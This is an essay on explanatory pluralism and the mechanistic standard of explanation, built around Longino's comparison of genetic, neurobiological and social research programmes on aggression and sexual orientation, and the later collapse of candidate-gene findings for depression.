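# Pluralism about scientific explanation and the limits of the mechanistic standard in the behavioural sciences

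## Explanation, mechanism and pluralism: the terms of the dispute

Explanatory pluralism is the view that several accounts of a phenomenon, or several forms of explanation, can be correct, and that none of them need be complete or more fundamental than the others. Explanatory monism is the opposite view, that each phenomenon has one correct and complete account, or that explanation has one proper form. Much of the recent argument is about mechanistic explanation, which shows how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce a phenomenon. Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience treat mechanistic explanation as the standard that other explanations must meet. That standard is particularly hard to maintain in the behavioural sciences, because they offer so many different explanations of the same behaviour.

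Suppose a six-year-old boy hits another child in a playground. A neuroscientist might explain this by the way his brain handles serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. A geneticist might cite a gene variant that affects how his body breaks serotonin down. A researcher who studies families might cite how his parents treat him and each other, and a psychologist of learning might note that the last four times he hit someone, he got the swing. According to Longino (2012), in *Knowledge for What?*, a comparison of research programmes on human behaviour, most researchers accept that factors of all these types contribute, but they argue about which one predominates and how to measure each one's share.

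Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and the four answers may not have the same one. It could be this blow on this afternoon, or it could be the boy's disposition to hit. Longino identifies dispositions as the usual object of behavioural research, which treats single episodes as signs of them. The explanandum could also be a difference between people. A behaviour geneticist who estimates heritability asks how much of the variation in a population is associated with genetic variation, and the resulting figure does not explain why a particular boy hit anyone. Some apparent disagreements disappear once each party states its explanandum. Others remain, and to understand why, one needs to know what the parties think an explanation is.

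### Laws, flagpoles and interventions

In the mid-twentieth century, the leading account of explanation was Carl Hempel's. He held that an explanation is an argument from premises that include at least one law of nature and a statement of the particular conditions to a conclusion that describes the explanandum. To explain why the pressure in a sealed, rigid can doubled, one cites the gas law and the fact that the absolute temperature doubled. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ only in whether anyone knew the conclusion beforehand.

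A flagpole raises a problem for this view. If a pole of height *h* stands in sunlight and the sun's elevation is *θ*, its shadow on level ground has the length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height looks like a good explanation of the shadow. But the equation can also be rearranged as *h* = *s* tan *θ*. If the shadow is 10 metres long and the sun's elevation is 45 degrees, the pole must be 10 metres tall. This derivation is just as valid and relies on the same law, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres tall. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs the flagpole with a barometer, whose fall lets people predict a storm but does not help cause it. In both cases an explanation has to cite causes, whereas a correct prediction can infer a cause from its effect or rely on something that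 does not cause the predicted event.

Hempel's account also faces a difficulty in the life sciences, where laws are scarce. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, observe that universal laws have few if any applications in molecular biology and neurobiology. For example, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, though biologists use such binding to explain a great deal.

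James Woodward's 2003 account replaces laws with interventions. An intervention is a change made to one variable to test whether another changes with it, and it must affect the second variable only through the first. Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. A generalisation explains when it continues to hold under such interventions, because we can then use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The flagpole is no longer a problem, because sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow, while lengthening the shadow by sloping the ground leaves the pole unchanged. Similarly, pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

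This test does not require anyone to look inside the system. If a teacher makes sure that hitting no longer gets the boy the swing, and he hits less, the teacher has evidence that the reward was a cause, whatever happened in his brain. Woodward has used this point against mechanists. According to a review in Phenomenological Reviews, he argues that mechanists who do without counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened otherwise) cannot make sense of causal interactions between the parts of a mechanism, or of the causal explanations that people give without knowing any mechanism. The reviewer also warns that if mechanists borrow Woodward's theory to solve this problem, mechanistic explanations may turn out to be just one subset of causal explanations. Some mechanists, including Carl Craver and David Kaplan, have borrowed from it anyway. They still disagree with plain interventionists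 about whether knowing a cause is enough for an explanation without knowing what happens between cause and effect.

### What a mechanistic explanation contains

The modern mechanists are a fairly small group. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) names William Bechtel, Craver, Lindley Darden, Peter Machamer and Stuart Glennan, and counts the article by Machamer, Darden and Craver among the most cited in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. That article defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions.

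Machamer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The membrane contains protein channels that admit sodium ions when open. Each channel has a corkscrew-shaped gate with evenly spaced positive charges. When a wave of electrical change spreads along the membrane, it repels those charges and rotates the corkscrew, which opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, and their pattern of charges lets sodium through more readily than other ions. Sodium flows in and the inside of the cell becomes positive, peaking at roughly 50 millivolts. The entities here are the channel, its parts and the ions. The activities are repelling, rotating, opening and flowing. Organisation matters because the corkscrew would not turn in the right way if its charges were elsewhere,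 and the steps have to happen in order.

In a complete description of this kind, each stage produces the next by some activity that the researchers can specify. How far down the description has to go depends on the field. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions and don't go into the quantum physics of chemical bonds. Machamer and colleagues call a description with a missing stage a mechanism sketch, and their example is protein synthesis. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where proteins form and where the energy comes from, but it contained no step that would put the amino acids in the right order. James Watson filled that gap in 1954 by suggesting that amino acids drop into differently shaped holes along a strand of RNA. This mechanism was intelligible but wrong. That RNA turned out to be very similar from species to species, so its holes could hardly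 account for such different proteins. The ordering depends on messenger RNA and transfer RNA, which neither diagram contained. Evidently an explanation can have the form mechanists ask for and still be false.

Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives it, as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation, and whose working as a whole is responsible for one or more phenomena. In *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (2005), they also stress how far scientists' practice departs from Hempel's view of explanations as arguments, since biologists present mechanisms in diagrams rather than sentences and reason about them with simulations rather than deductions. Accounts of mechanism differ in emphasis, but Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*,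 finds a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon, and that a mechanistic explanation gives information about it.

The definition covers two kinds of explanation. One explains how the boy came to be a child who hits by tracing his development. The other explains how his nervous system, as it now is, turns a dispute over a swing into a blow by describing its working parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the first kind etiological and the second constitutive, and treats both as mechanistic. The genetic, social and learning-history answers could therefore all contribute to an etiological explanation, provided that someone fills in enough of the steps, while the neural answer belongs to a constitutive one. A mechanist does not have to choose among the four.

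Constitutive explanations come from two procedures, decomposition and localisation, which Bechtel and Robert Richardson described in a 1993 book and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to reverse engineering. Decomposition divides what a system does into component operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part. A psychologist who studies memory for events might first divide it into encoding, storage and retrieval, and then divide encoding according to whether the information concerns time or place. Localisation would then mean finding the brain structures that carry out each operation. This approach relies on what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability, meaning that the pieces within a component interact more, or more strongly, with each other than with anything outside it. It also presupposes that the arrangement of the parts makes a difference, as it does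 to whether a clock runs but not to the mass of a sandpile.

Craver's mutual manipulability test distinguishes the working parts of a mechanism from things that merely sit inside the system. The researcher changes the part and observes the whole, for example by silencing a brain region and checking whether the person can still recall last Tuesday. The researcher also changes the whole and observes the part, by asking the person to recall something and recording whether activity in the region changes. If silencing the region impairs recall and the recall task changes the region's activity, the researcher has good grounds to count the region as a component of the mechanism for recall. A region that becomes active during recall but whose loss leaves recall intact would fail the test.

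Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the downward half of the test makes it incoherent. A proper intervention, in Woodward's sense, must affect its target only through the variable it changes. But a whole consists of its parts, so anything that alters the behaviour of the whole also alters some of the parts, and we cannot cleanly change the whole to see whether the parts change as a result. The objection leaves laboratory practice largely unaffected, since neuroscientists do run both types of experiment and learn from them, but it does mean that mechanists need a better account of what those experiments establish.

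The last element of the standard applies to models written as equations. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that such a model explains a phenomenon only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations among those parts. A model that fails this requirement is a phenomenal model, which may describe or predict the phenomenon very accurately but does not explain it.

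The Hodgkin-Huxley equation shows how demanding the mechanistic standard is. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the electric current across the membrane of a nerve cell, with separate terms for sodium, for potassium and for leakage by other ions. It reproduces the shape of the nerve impulse, but it contains three quantities that they adjusted to fit their data, at a time when nobody knew about the gates in the membrane's ion channels. Craver has argued that the equation therefore described the impulse without explaining it, and was at best the sketch of an explanation. Years later physiologists found that the fitted quantities correspond to features of the gates. Arnon Levy disagrees with Craver because the equation already decomposed the total current into the contribution of each type of ion. On either reading, a mechanist decides whether the equation is explanatory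 by whether its terms stand for something in the cell, and not by its predictions, which were as good in 1952 as they were afterwards.

### The case for the mechanistic standard

Mechanists defend the standard first of all because it separates explaining from describing. "He hit her because he is aggressive" may help predict what the boy will do next week, but it only places the blow in a larger class of blows. For Machamer and colleagues, to explain is "not merely to redescribe one regularity as a series of several". Kaplan (2011) makes the same case for computational models in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*. He adds that the standard makes sense of how modellers refine a model, since they do so by filling in more of the mechanism.

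The distinction is real, but mechanists are not the only ones who can draw it. Woodward's test rules out the shadow and the barometer without mentioning parts. The two views differ on cases like the gas law. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that the law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it is only a general description of the fact that they do. For an interventionist, whether the law merely redescribes the fact depends on the explanandum. The law cannot explain the regularity itself, and for that one has to turn to the molecules. But it can help explain why this balloon expanded on this radiator, because it can be used to work out what would have happened at a lower temperature, which is explanatory on Woodward's account.

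A second reason is practical. Someone who knows the stages of a process knows where it can be interrupted. The account of the sodium channel suggests that blocking the pore will stop the impulse, and in an example from Machamer and colleagues, an account of protein synthesis lets a biologist say how altering a single base of DNA would alter the protein. The gaps in a sketch are also useful because they show researchers what to look for next, as those in Zamecnik's diagram did. This is a strong argument for wanting mechanisms, but a weaker one for the claim that nothing else explains, because people often learn where to intervene without them. Research on social environments describes no neurons, but, as Longino points out, it lets researchers compare how well different changes to those environments modify behaviour.

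Mechanists differ over how much to claim. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) confined their article to molecular biology and neurobiology, and expressly did not claim that all explanations describe mechanisms. Lauren Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, attributes to Kaplan and Craver (2011) the stronger thesis that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, and disputes it. Pluralists object to this thesis but not to the more modest position of 2000.

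### Monism and three pluralist claims

Longino defines monism as the view that there is one correct, comprehensive account of a phenomenon, and that investigators can find it by comparing the alternatives. She takes pluralism to allow that some of the available accounts may be false, but to hold that several may be correct and that no one should expect any of them to be comprehensive. Pluralism also holds that researchers can compare rival hypotheses within an approach, but cannot compare whole approaches with one another once those approaches meet a minimal empirical requirement.

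The monism she describes is about accounts, whereas a mechanist who accepts the mapping requirement is a monist about the form of explanation. Neither position entails the other. Such a mechanist can use a dozen models of memory while holding that each brings out an aspect of one multilevel mechanism. The term "pluralism" also covers at least three different claims.

The mildest form of pluralism holds that different questions need different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021, revised February 2026) presents this as a common view of why explanations vary so much. On this view, the type and level of explanation people look for depend on their questions, which depend on their interests. Why a boy hit someone today, when he was calm yesterday, is a different question from why he hits more than his sister does, and his learning history may help answer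 one but be useless for the other. Hardly anyone denies this. A monist can accept it and add that all the answers belong to a single complete account.

A monist cannot say the same of the claim that several incongruent accounts of one phenomenon can be correct. These accounts explain the same thing but still do not fit together, because they divide up the possible causes differently and measure them on different assumptions. Longino holds that this happens in research on behaviour. To allow for it, she proposes a looser notion of correctness called "conformation", an umbrella term that covers truth, approximation and various kinds of structural similarity. Pluralists often compare scientific accounts to maps. A street map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate, although they differ in almost everything they show. The comparison is limited because those two maps never contradict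 each other. In the harder cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, scientists use models that make conflicting assumptions about the same features of the same system, and it is far from obvious in what sense all of these models could be correct.

Coexistence alone does not support the claim either. Sandra Mitchell distinguishes competitive pluralism, in which a scientific community pursues rival accounts until one wins, from compatible pluralism, in which the alternatives are permanent because the system has many levels and components. Any sensible monist would approve of competitive pluralism as a way to run research. Mitchell also expects compatible accounts to lend themselves to integration, so her compatible pluralism is weaker than Longino's pluralism, which allows incongruent accounts.

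Finally, some pluralists claim that there are several forms of explanation. One example comes from Königsberg, where people wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could. A walker who enters an area of land by one bridge must leave it by another, so every area except the first and the last needs an even number of bridges, and all four areas in Königsberg had an odd number. Euler's proof explains why every attempt failed, but it doesn't describe how people walked or the order in which they tried the bridges. It is a non-mechanistic explanation, one that answers a why-question without describing the parts and activities that produce the explanandum. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein make a similar claim for dynamical explanation, which uses equations for how a system's overall variables change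 over time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many mechanists hope to bring explanations by purposes and intentions under a broadly causal-mechanical view, but explanations like Euler's may reflect a deeper disagreement about what explanation is.

Support for one of these claims is not necessarily support for another. The genetic and social accounts of aggression might prove impossible to combine, but both would still be causal explanations, so this would not be evidence that explanation takes several forms. Conversely, a complete account of the nerve cell might include an equation and a mechanism that each explain in their own right, without conflict. Pluralists sometimes argue for the mild claim about questions and then write as if they had established the stronger one about accounts. Some mechanists wrongly dismiss the other claims because the mild one is harmless.

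### The pluralist stance

Stephen Kellert, Longino and C. Kenneth Waters set out a programme for pluralism in their 2006 introduction to the collection *Scientific Pluralism*. Stephen Ross (2025) quotes their definitions at length in a doctoral thesis at McMaster University. Kellert, Longino and Waters oppose the monist view that a science ultimately aims at a single, complete and comprehensive account of its part of the world, based on one set of fundamental principles; that the nature of the world allows such an account; and that methods for producing it exist, at least in principle. On this view, scientists should judge their methods by whether they can lead to the account, and their theories largely by how close they come to it.

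The editors' pluralism, by contrast, is the view that "there are no definitive arguments for monism", and that the variety of approaches in many sciences is not necessarily a deficiency. They call the attitude that goes with it the pluralist stance. They do not assert that the world is irreducibly plural. On their view, whether a given phenomenon has a single complete account is an empirical question, which philosophers should approach by studying how the science of that phenomenon has developed, and the answer may differ from one field to the next. Amy Ione (2007), reviewing *Scientific Pluralism*, admired the contributors' refusal to commit in advance to either unity or multiplicity, but regretted that the book included no critic of pluralism to test the argument.

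Ross supplies some of the missing criticism. He finds three commitments in the stance: that philosophy of science should draw its conclusions from scientific practice, that it should not prescribe where science must end up, and that the plural structure of science explains its success. The third goes well beyond keeping an open mind, and Ross thinks it distorts how pluralists read history. When scientists in a successful field have fought over whose approach was right, pluralists tend to treat the fight as unnecessary or unreasonable, although it may have driven the competing parties to improve their work. He also argues that the stance leads to relativism, because if each research community judges success by its own criteria, no standard remains for telling a real conflict from a tolerable difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more cautiously describes the boundary between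 pluralism and relativism as contested.

Ross's point about history counts against one way of applying the stance, but not against its modest core. One can treat the existence of a complete account as an open question without supposing that science succeeds because of plurality. But if the question is open, evidence can count for either answer. Geneticists and family researchers have not merged their accounts of aggression, which is some evidence that the accounts will not merge. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the obstacle is a shortage of data or assumptions that each approach needs in order to work. Longino thinks the obstacle is the assumptions, though she grants that some future approach might meet the conditions that monism requires.

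## Comparing research programmes: Longino on aggression and sexual orientation

Longino reached her view by comparing research programmes, first in a series of papers and then in a 2013 book, *Studying Human Behavior*. She chose aggression and sexual orientation, two families of behaviour that many disciplines study. She read research reports, meta-analyses (which pool the results of earlier studies), disputes between researchers, and press coverage of their findings. For each approach, she asked what its researchers wanted to know, what they measured, and what they had to assume for their data to count as evidence. She left out evolutionary explanations because they concern how a behaviour arose in a species rather than how it develops in a person.

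### The approaches and their evidence

Quantitative behaviour geneticists estimate heritability, the genetic share of the variation in a population, by comparing relatives. The simplest method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. Suppose that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings and that genetic effects are additive. Let *h*² be the heritability and *c*² the share of variation due to surroundings that twins have in common. The correlation between identical twins is then *h*² + *c*², and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½*h*² + *c*². Doubling the difference between these correlations gives Falconer's formula, *h*² = 2(*r*<sub>identical</sub> − *r*<sub>fraternal</sub>). For personality traits the two correlations are typically near .50 and .25, so the estimated heritability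 is about .50.

Longino's example is a study of 331 pairs of twins raised together and 71 pairs raised apart, which she reports as supporting a heritability of .8 for antisocial or aggressive behaviour. The paper she cites, *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988), has the same numbers of twins but uses a different questionnaire from the one she names and gives lower figures. Its full model puts heritability between .39 and .58 on 14 personality scales, one of which measures aggression. The error doesn't affect her argument, which concerns how researchers arrive at such figures. Twins raised apart are useful here because they don't share a household, so researchers need not assume that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar upbringings.

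Other estimates vary widely. Mason and Frick (1994), in *The Heritability of Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 12 twin studies and three adoption studies and attributed about half the variance to genetic effects, but Longino notes that the twin results in their analysis ranged from 0 to .84. Some of this variation comes from what researchers count as aggression and whom they ask about it. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of research on planned rather than provoked aggression, gives twin estimates from 0% to 64% and attributes the spread partly to whether children or other people supplied the reports.

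Twin researchers have studied sexual orientation in the same way. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Female Sexual Orientation* reports a correlation for sexual attraction of .28 between identical twins and .04 between fraternal twins, and its best-fitting model gave a heritability of .25. Falconer's formula would give .48, which is too high because identical twins share every genetic influence and should therefore correlate at least as strongly as the trait is heritable. The formula assumes that genetic effects add up, but the very low fraternal correlation led the researchers to suspect dominance, in which one version of a gene masks another. The same data can thus give a heritability of .25 or .48, depending on the method.

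Molecular behaviour geneticists look for the genes themselves. In 1993 Han Brunner and colleagues reported on a Dutch family. According to Longino, 14 of its men had episodes of aggressive behaviour, five of them extremely violent, and all 14 shared a variation in a region of the X chromosome that codes for monoamine oxidase A (MAOA), an enzyme that helps process serotonin. To draw a conclusion from such a family, researchers must know how common the behaviour is in the general population and assume that their sample is large enough to reveal a relevant variant. Common variants of the gene proved less informative than this rare mutation. Moffitt (2005), in a review of behavioural-genetic research on antisocial behaviour, discussed how researchers should interpret the finding that the common MAOA variation had no effect on behaviour by itself.

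Neurobiologists look for the brain structures and processes involved. Earlier work had connected serotonin with aggression, but it was unclear whether the problem was the brain's production of serotonin or its response to it. Emil Coccaro and colleagues investigated the response in ten subjects and five controls. As Longino describes the experiment, they gave the subjects, but not the controls, a drug that blocks serotonin receptors, and then administered buspirone, which acts like serotonin. The body releases the hormone prolactin when serotonin or a substitute binds to the receptors, so prolactin indicates how well the receptors work. Relative to their own baselines, the subjects had lower prolactin than the controls. Longino takes this to implicate the receptors and not the production of serotonin. The researchers did intervene, but they measured prolactin, not aggression. The link to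 aggression comes from a separate finding that people with less prolactin tend to be more aggressive and irritable. Fifteen people are also a small basis for any general claim.

Researchers who study social environments often work from records. Cathy Widom and her colleagues compared 416 adults who had been physically or sexually abused as children with 283 who had no documented history of abuse. Antisocial personality diagnoses were nearly twice as common in the first group, at 13.5% against 7.1%. The researchers concluded that childhood abuse is a significant cause of adult violence, and that helping its victims could reduce later crime. A behaviour geneticist might object that violent parents may also pass on genes that incline their children to violence. Comparing records cannot rule this out unless those genes are equally common in both groups, which social researchers generally have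 to assume.

Others observe families directly. One team watched 44 families of boys aged eight and nine do tasks together in a laboratory. When one parent was hostile to the boy, he tended to be hostile to the other parent, and boys who were hostile to their mothers tended to have fathers with negative attitudes towards them too. The team suggested that coaching the parents might keep the boys from becoming seriously antisocial. This assumes that the parents' behaviour is the cause, but a difficult boy could also set his parents against each other.

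Two further approaches combine several kinds of causes. Developmental systems theorists, including Susan Oyama and Gilbert Gottlieb, hold that the causes of development interact so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. They study the organism and its surroundings as one system and ask how each state leads to the next. Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt instead look for a gene variant and an environmental stressor that together raise the risk of a particular disorder, and suppose that both act on the nervous system.

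Caspi and Moffitt's best-known study, from 2003, concerned the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns serotonin to the nerve cell that released it. The gene for this protein has a stretch that can be short or long. In *Pluralism, social action and the causal space of human behavior* (Tabery, Preda and Longino, 2014), a symposium on Longino's book, Tabery reports that people with two short copies who had been through four or more stressful life events had about a 40% probability of an episode of major depression. The probability was 60% if they had also been maltreated in childhood. People with two long copies were much less vulnerable to stress.

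### The causal space

Longino arranges the possible causes in a grid she calls the causal space. Its eight cells are particular gene variants, the whole genome, the environment in the womb, physiology (such as hormones and neurotransmitters), brain anatomy, the environment that children in a family share (such as the parents' attitudes to discipline), the environment they do not share (such as birth order and friends), and socio-economic status. Researchers using any one approach measure only some of the cells and must make assumptions about the rest.

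| Approach | What its researchers measure | How they treat the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative behaviour genetics | Genetic relatedness, with other variation divided into shared and non-shared environment | Physiology and anatomy vary at random or follow from the genes |
| Molecular behaviour genetics | Gene variants or the whole genome | Other factors may interact with the genes, but go unmeasured |
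| Social-environmental research | Family, peers, and social and economic circumstances | Biological differences are negligible or average out |
| Neurobiology | Brain structure and chemistry | Genes and surroundings may shape the brain, though only some studies control for family environment |
| Developmental systems theory | In principle, every cell and every interaction | Nothing stays fixed, since all the factors change together |
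| Caspi and Moffitt's model | A gene variant, a stressor and, where possible, a neural response | The model omits the whole genome, the womb and socio-economic status |

Suppose that an illness during pregnancy makes a boy more irritable later. A behaviour geneticist would class the illness as an environmental cause, because she counts everything that is not genetic as environmental. A social researcher comparing homes and schools would leave it out, because she treats the biological background as uniform. Identical twins raised apart still shared a womb, so if a researcher estimates heritability directly from their similarity, any similarity that the illness produced will look genetic.

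The word "environment" has the same problem. Rebecca Kukla, in a review of *Studying Human Behavior*, notes that in behaviour genetics the word covers everything except genes, while in neurobiology it covers everything except neural structure. A claim that half of a behaviour is "due to the environment" therefore means little until one knows which sense the researcher meant.

### From the grid to pluralism

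Longino argues that researchers cannot give up their assumptions about the unmeasured cells, because their data would then no longer be evidence. The difference between 13.5% and 7.1% is evidence about abuse only if the two groups are otherwise similar. But different approaches need different assumptions, so they may assign different values to the same factor, and when they do, neither side's data can settle who is right. Each side can also truthfully say that the other misses causes that its own methods detect. Longino therefore denies that evidence can decide between whole approaches.

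Longino thinks that something like the developmental systems picture is probably correct. But testing it against the narrower approaches would require measuring all the factors and the strength of all their interactions simultaneously, which no present technique can do. Caspi and Moffitt's model is easier to test but covers only disorders, not behaviour in general. Since researchers in each approach have produced useful results, and nobody can rank the approaches or merge them into a complete account, Longino recommends accepting several partial accounts.

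According to Weaver and Fehr's review of *Studying Human Behavior*, Longino also argues in the book that it isn't clear that studies can contradict or replicate one another unless they concern "the same behavior, assessed in the same way" and with the same concepts. This goes further than her 2012 chapter, where she wrote that the approaches use similar techniques to measure the behaviour itself but differ in how they measure its causes.

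Definitions also have social effects. Weaver and Fehr cite Longino's example of defining aggression as the unauthorised infliction of harm. This definition excludes the harm prisons do to inmates, and where race affects who goes to prison, it makes aggression look like a trait of the racial groups that the courts punish most. Longino likewise objects to research on the causes of homosexuality that does not also examine the causes of heterosexuality, because it reinforces the idea that homosexuality is a problem.

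### Choosing an approach by its use

Even if several approaches are acceptable, a school or a health ministry has to decide which to rely on. Longino therefore adds a form of pragmatism to her pluralism. Once an approach has met the empirical standard, people should judge it by the questions it can answer and the interventions it makes possible. Social research suits questions about changing a child's surroundings. Behaviour genetics offers clues to what particular genes do and narrows the search for the physiological processes that link genes to behaviour. When Caspi and Moffitt's approach succeeds, it can suggest a therapy for a disorder. Even developmental systems theory is useful in practice, because it discourages people from applying single-factor findings too hastily.

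This is sensible advice when the practical question already belongs to one approach. A school that wants the boy in the playground to hit less has little use for an estimate of heritability. But the rule doesn't help much when interventions from different approaches compete for the same money. Suppose a city can afford either parent coaching or drug treatment for aggressive boys. It could assign the boys at random to one or the other and count how often they hit someone over the following year. The results would show which intervention worked better, and so would compare the practical value of the two approaches by a single standard. They would not show what made the boys aggressive, because a treatment can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does when it relieves a headache.

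To make that comparison, the city needs a measure of aggression that both sides accept. Longino's 2012 position allows for such a measure, but the position in her book makes it doubtful that there could be one. Her pragmatism therefore fits better with her earlier, weaker claim that the approaches disagree mainly over how to measure causes.

### Tabery on integration

Tabery thinks that Longino forces an unnecessary choice between integrative and ineliminable pluralism. In integrative pluralism, which he and Mitchell defend, results from one approach inform work in another. Longino treats this as a stage on the way to a single account. She defends ineliminable pluralism, in which the approaches remain separate. Tabery argues that a field can be both integrative and ineliminably plural, and his example is the history of research on depression.

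In the 1980s George Brown found that stressful events such as divorce and serious illness contribute to depression, while twin and adoption studies suggested that genes do too. Neither line of research explained how. By 1990, pharmacologists and neurobiologists had connected depression with reduced activity of the serotonin transporter. Klaus-Peter Lesch then identified the short and long forms of the transporter gene. In 1996 he and his colleagues reported that cells with two long copies took up serotonin twice as efficiently as other cells, and that people with at least one short copy scored higher on neuroticism. By itself the gene accounted for only 3 to 4% of the variation. Daniel Weinberger's group found that people with a short copy had a stronger response to frightening stimuli in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Caspi and Moffitt added stressful life events to the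 account. Each group built on the others' findings, but their work didn't make twin studies or research on life events obsolete.

Longino replies with an invented population of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have some condition. She divides the population by whether people experienced a particular stressor and which of two gene variants they carry.

| | Condition, variant 1 | Condition, variant 2 | No condition, variant 1 | No condition, variant 2 |
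| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed to the stressor | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Not exposed | 15 | 15 | 400 | 400 |

Among exposed people, 50 of the 100 with variant 1 have the condition, compared with 20 of the 70 (29%) with variant 2. Among unexposed people, the rate is 15 in 415 for both variants. The gene and the stressor therefore interact. But half of the exposed people with variant 1 are well, and 30 of the 100 cases occur in people who never experienced the stressor. As Longino points out, the study explains neither group. It also doesn't describe how the gene and the stressor affect the nervous system. Longino concludes that "[t]he price of integration is partiality", because the study identifies one possible pathway that applies to only some cases.

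Longino's example shows that one study of this kind is incomplete, but it doesn't rule out completing it. Researchers could look for other stressors and variants in the 30 unexplained cases, and then for whatever protected the exposed people who stayed well. She suspects that this would not work for ordinary behaviour, which she thinks probably depends on many systems that can compensate for one another. A single gene variant would then make a visible difference only where that compensation is missing. Her conjecture is reasonable, but her comparison of the approaches does not test it.

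Tabery also holds that the method works for any trait that people have to a greater or lesser degree, not only for disorders. Caspi and Moffitt have used it to study IQ, and other researchers have extended it to memory. Longino leaves the question of integration open for each field rather than rejecting it everywhere.

### The failure of the candidate genes

The depression findings have also been hard to replicate. Longino first presented her chapter as a lecture in June 2008. About nine months later, Neil Risch, Kathleen Merikangas and colleagues published a meta-analysis that cast doubt on the link between the serotonin transporter gene and depression, and she added the result in a footnote. By 2014, according to Tabery, several dozen replication attempts had produced many positive and many negative results, and two meta-analyses were negative and one was positive. In 2019 Richard Border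 and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression, including this one, in much larger samples. Candidate genes are those that researchers choose to study in advance because their biology makes them plausible causes. The study found no clear support for any of the 18, alone or in combination with adversity.

Many geneticists have turned to genome-wide association studies, which scan the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a trait. Single variants usually have very small effects, so these studies need huge samples. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (2023) combines several forms of antisocial behaviour to gain statistical power, but this makes the explanandum less precise. The article reports heritabilities of 65% for aggressive behaviour and 48% for rule-breaking, and a genetic correlation between the two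 of only .38, which suggests that much of the genetic influence on one does not affect the other. A variant found in the combined data may therefore explain little about why people are physically violent.

This history shows that pluralism does not protect every approach from refutation. The candidate-gene researchers had assumed that their samples were large enough to detect the relevant variants, and larger studies showed that they were not. Longino can accept this, because she allows evidence to decide between claims within an approach. But she also argues for pluralism from the success of existing approaches, and one of the main studies supporting Caspi and Moffitt's model no longer counts as a success. Anyone who argues this way has to keep checking that the successes last.

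Tabery's case suffers as well, because the link between the genetic, neurological and environmental findings was unreliable, even though the findings seemed to support each other. His general point still holds, since researchers from different approaches did use one another's results. But they also repeated one another's mistakes, and the apparent agreement probably made those mistakes more convincing.

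A pluralist can still conclude that an approach has failed. In a review of *Studying Human Behavior*, Angela Potochnik criticises Longino for sometimes suggesting that anyone who finds fault with a whole approach must be a monist. Potochnik thinks that molecular genetics may often be the wrong place to look for the causes of behaviours like aggression, and that abandoning it for that purpose would not threaten pluralism.

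### Incomparable, or not yet compared

The assumptions Longino identifies are less of a barrier when researchers can test them. Social researchers assume that genetic differences average out. Tellegen and colleagues used twin data to test models in which only the environment produced differences in personality, and those models failed on all 14 scales. In their full model, the family environment that twins share made a negligible contribution to all but two scales. A social researcher might reply that a questionnaire study of twins doesn't measure what parents do. That objection is serious, but it is about evidence, and both sides could design a study to address it.

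Danish research on crime provides another test. *Understanding and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (National Academies, 1994) reports that twin data suggest a heritability of around 55%, while adoption data suggest about half that. If genetic effects simply added up, the two figures should be similar. Longino would expect them to differ because the methods rely on different assumptions. The report, however, treats the discrepancy as something to investigate and lists possible reasons, including that similar people tend to marry each other, changes over time and effects peculiar to twins. Comparing the methods helps researchers find out which assumptions are wrong.

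Researchers can also measure several cells of the grid in the same people. Moffitt describes adoption and twin designs that combine genetic information with direct measurements of the environment. *Urinary Amine and Organic Acid Metabolites Evaluated as Markers for Childhood Aggression* reports physiological measurements from 1,530 children, including twins, and estimates the heritability of their aggression scores at .63. Replying to critics of behaviour genetics, the psychologist Paige Harden and a co-author argue that it shares many of the pitfalls and promises of environmental research. They compare randomised trials with genetic studies within families, where chance determines which of a parent's variants each sibling inherits. Such work lets people compare claims from different approaches piece by piece, though it does not provide a complete account of aggression. Much of the incomparability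 in Longino's grid therefore seems to reflect a gap in current measurement.

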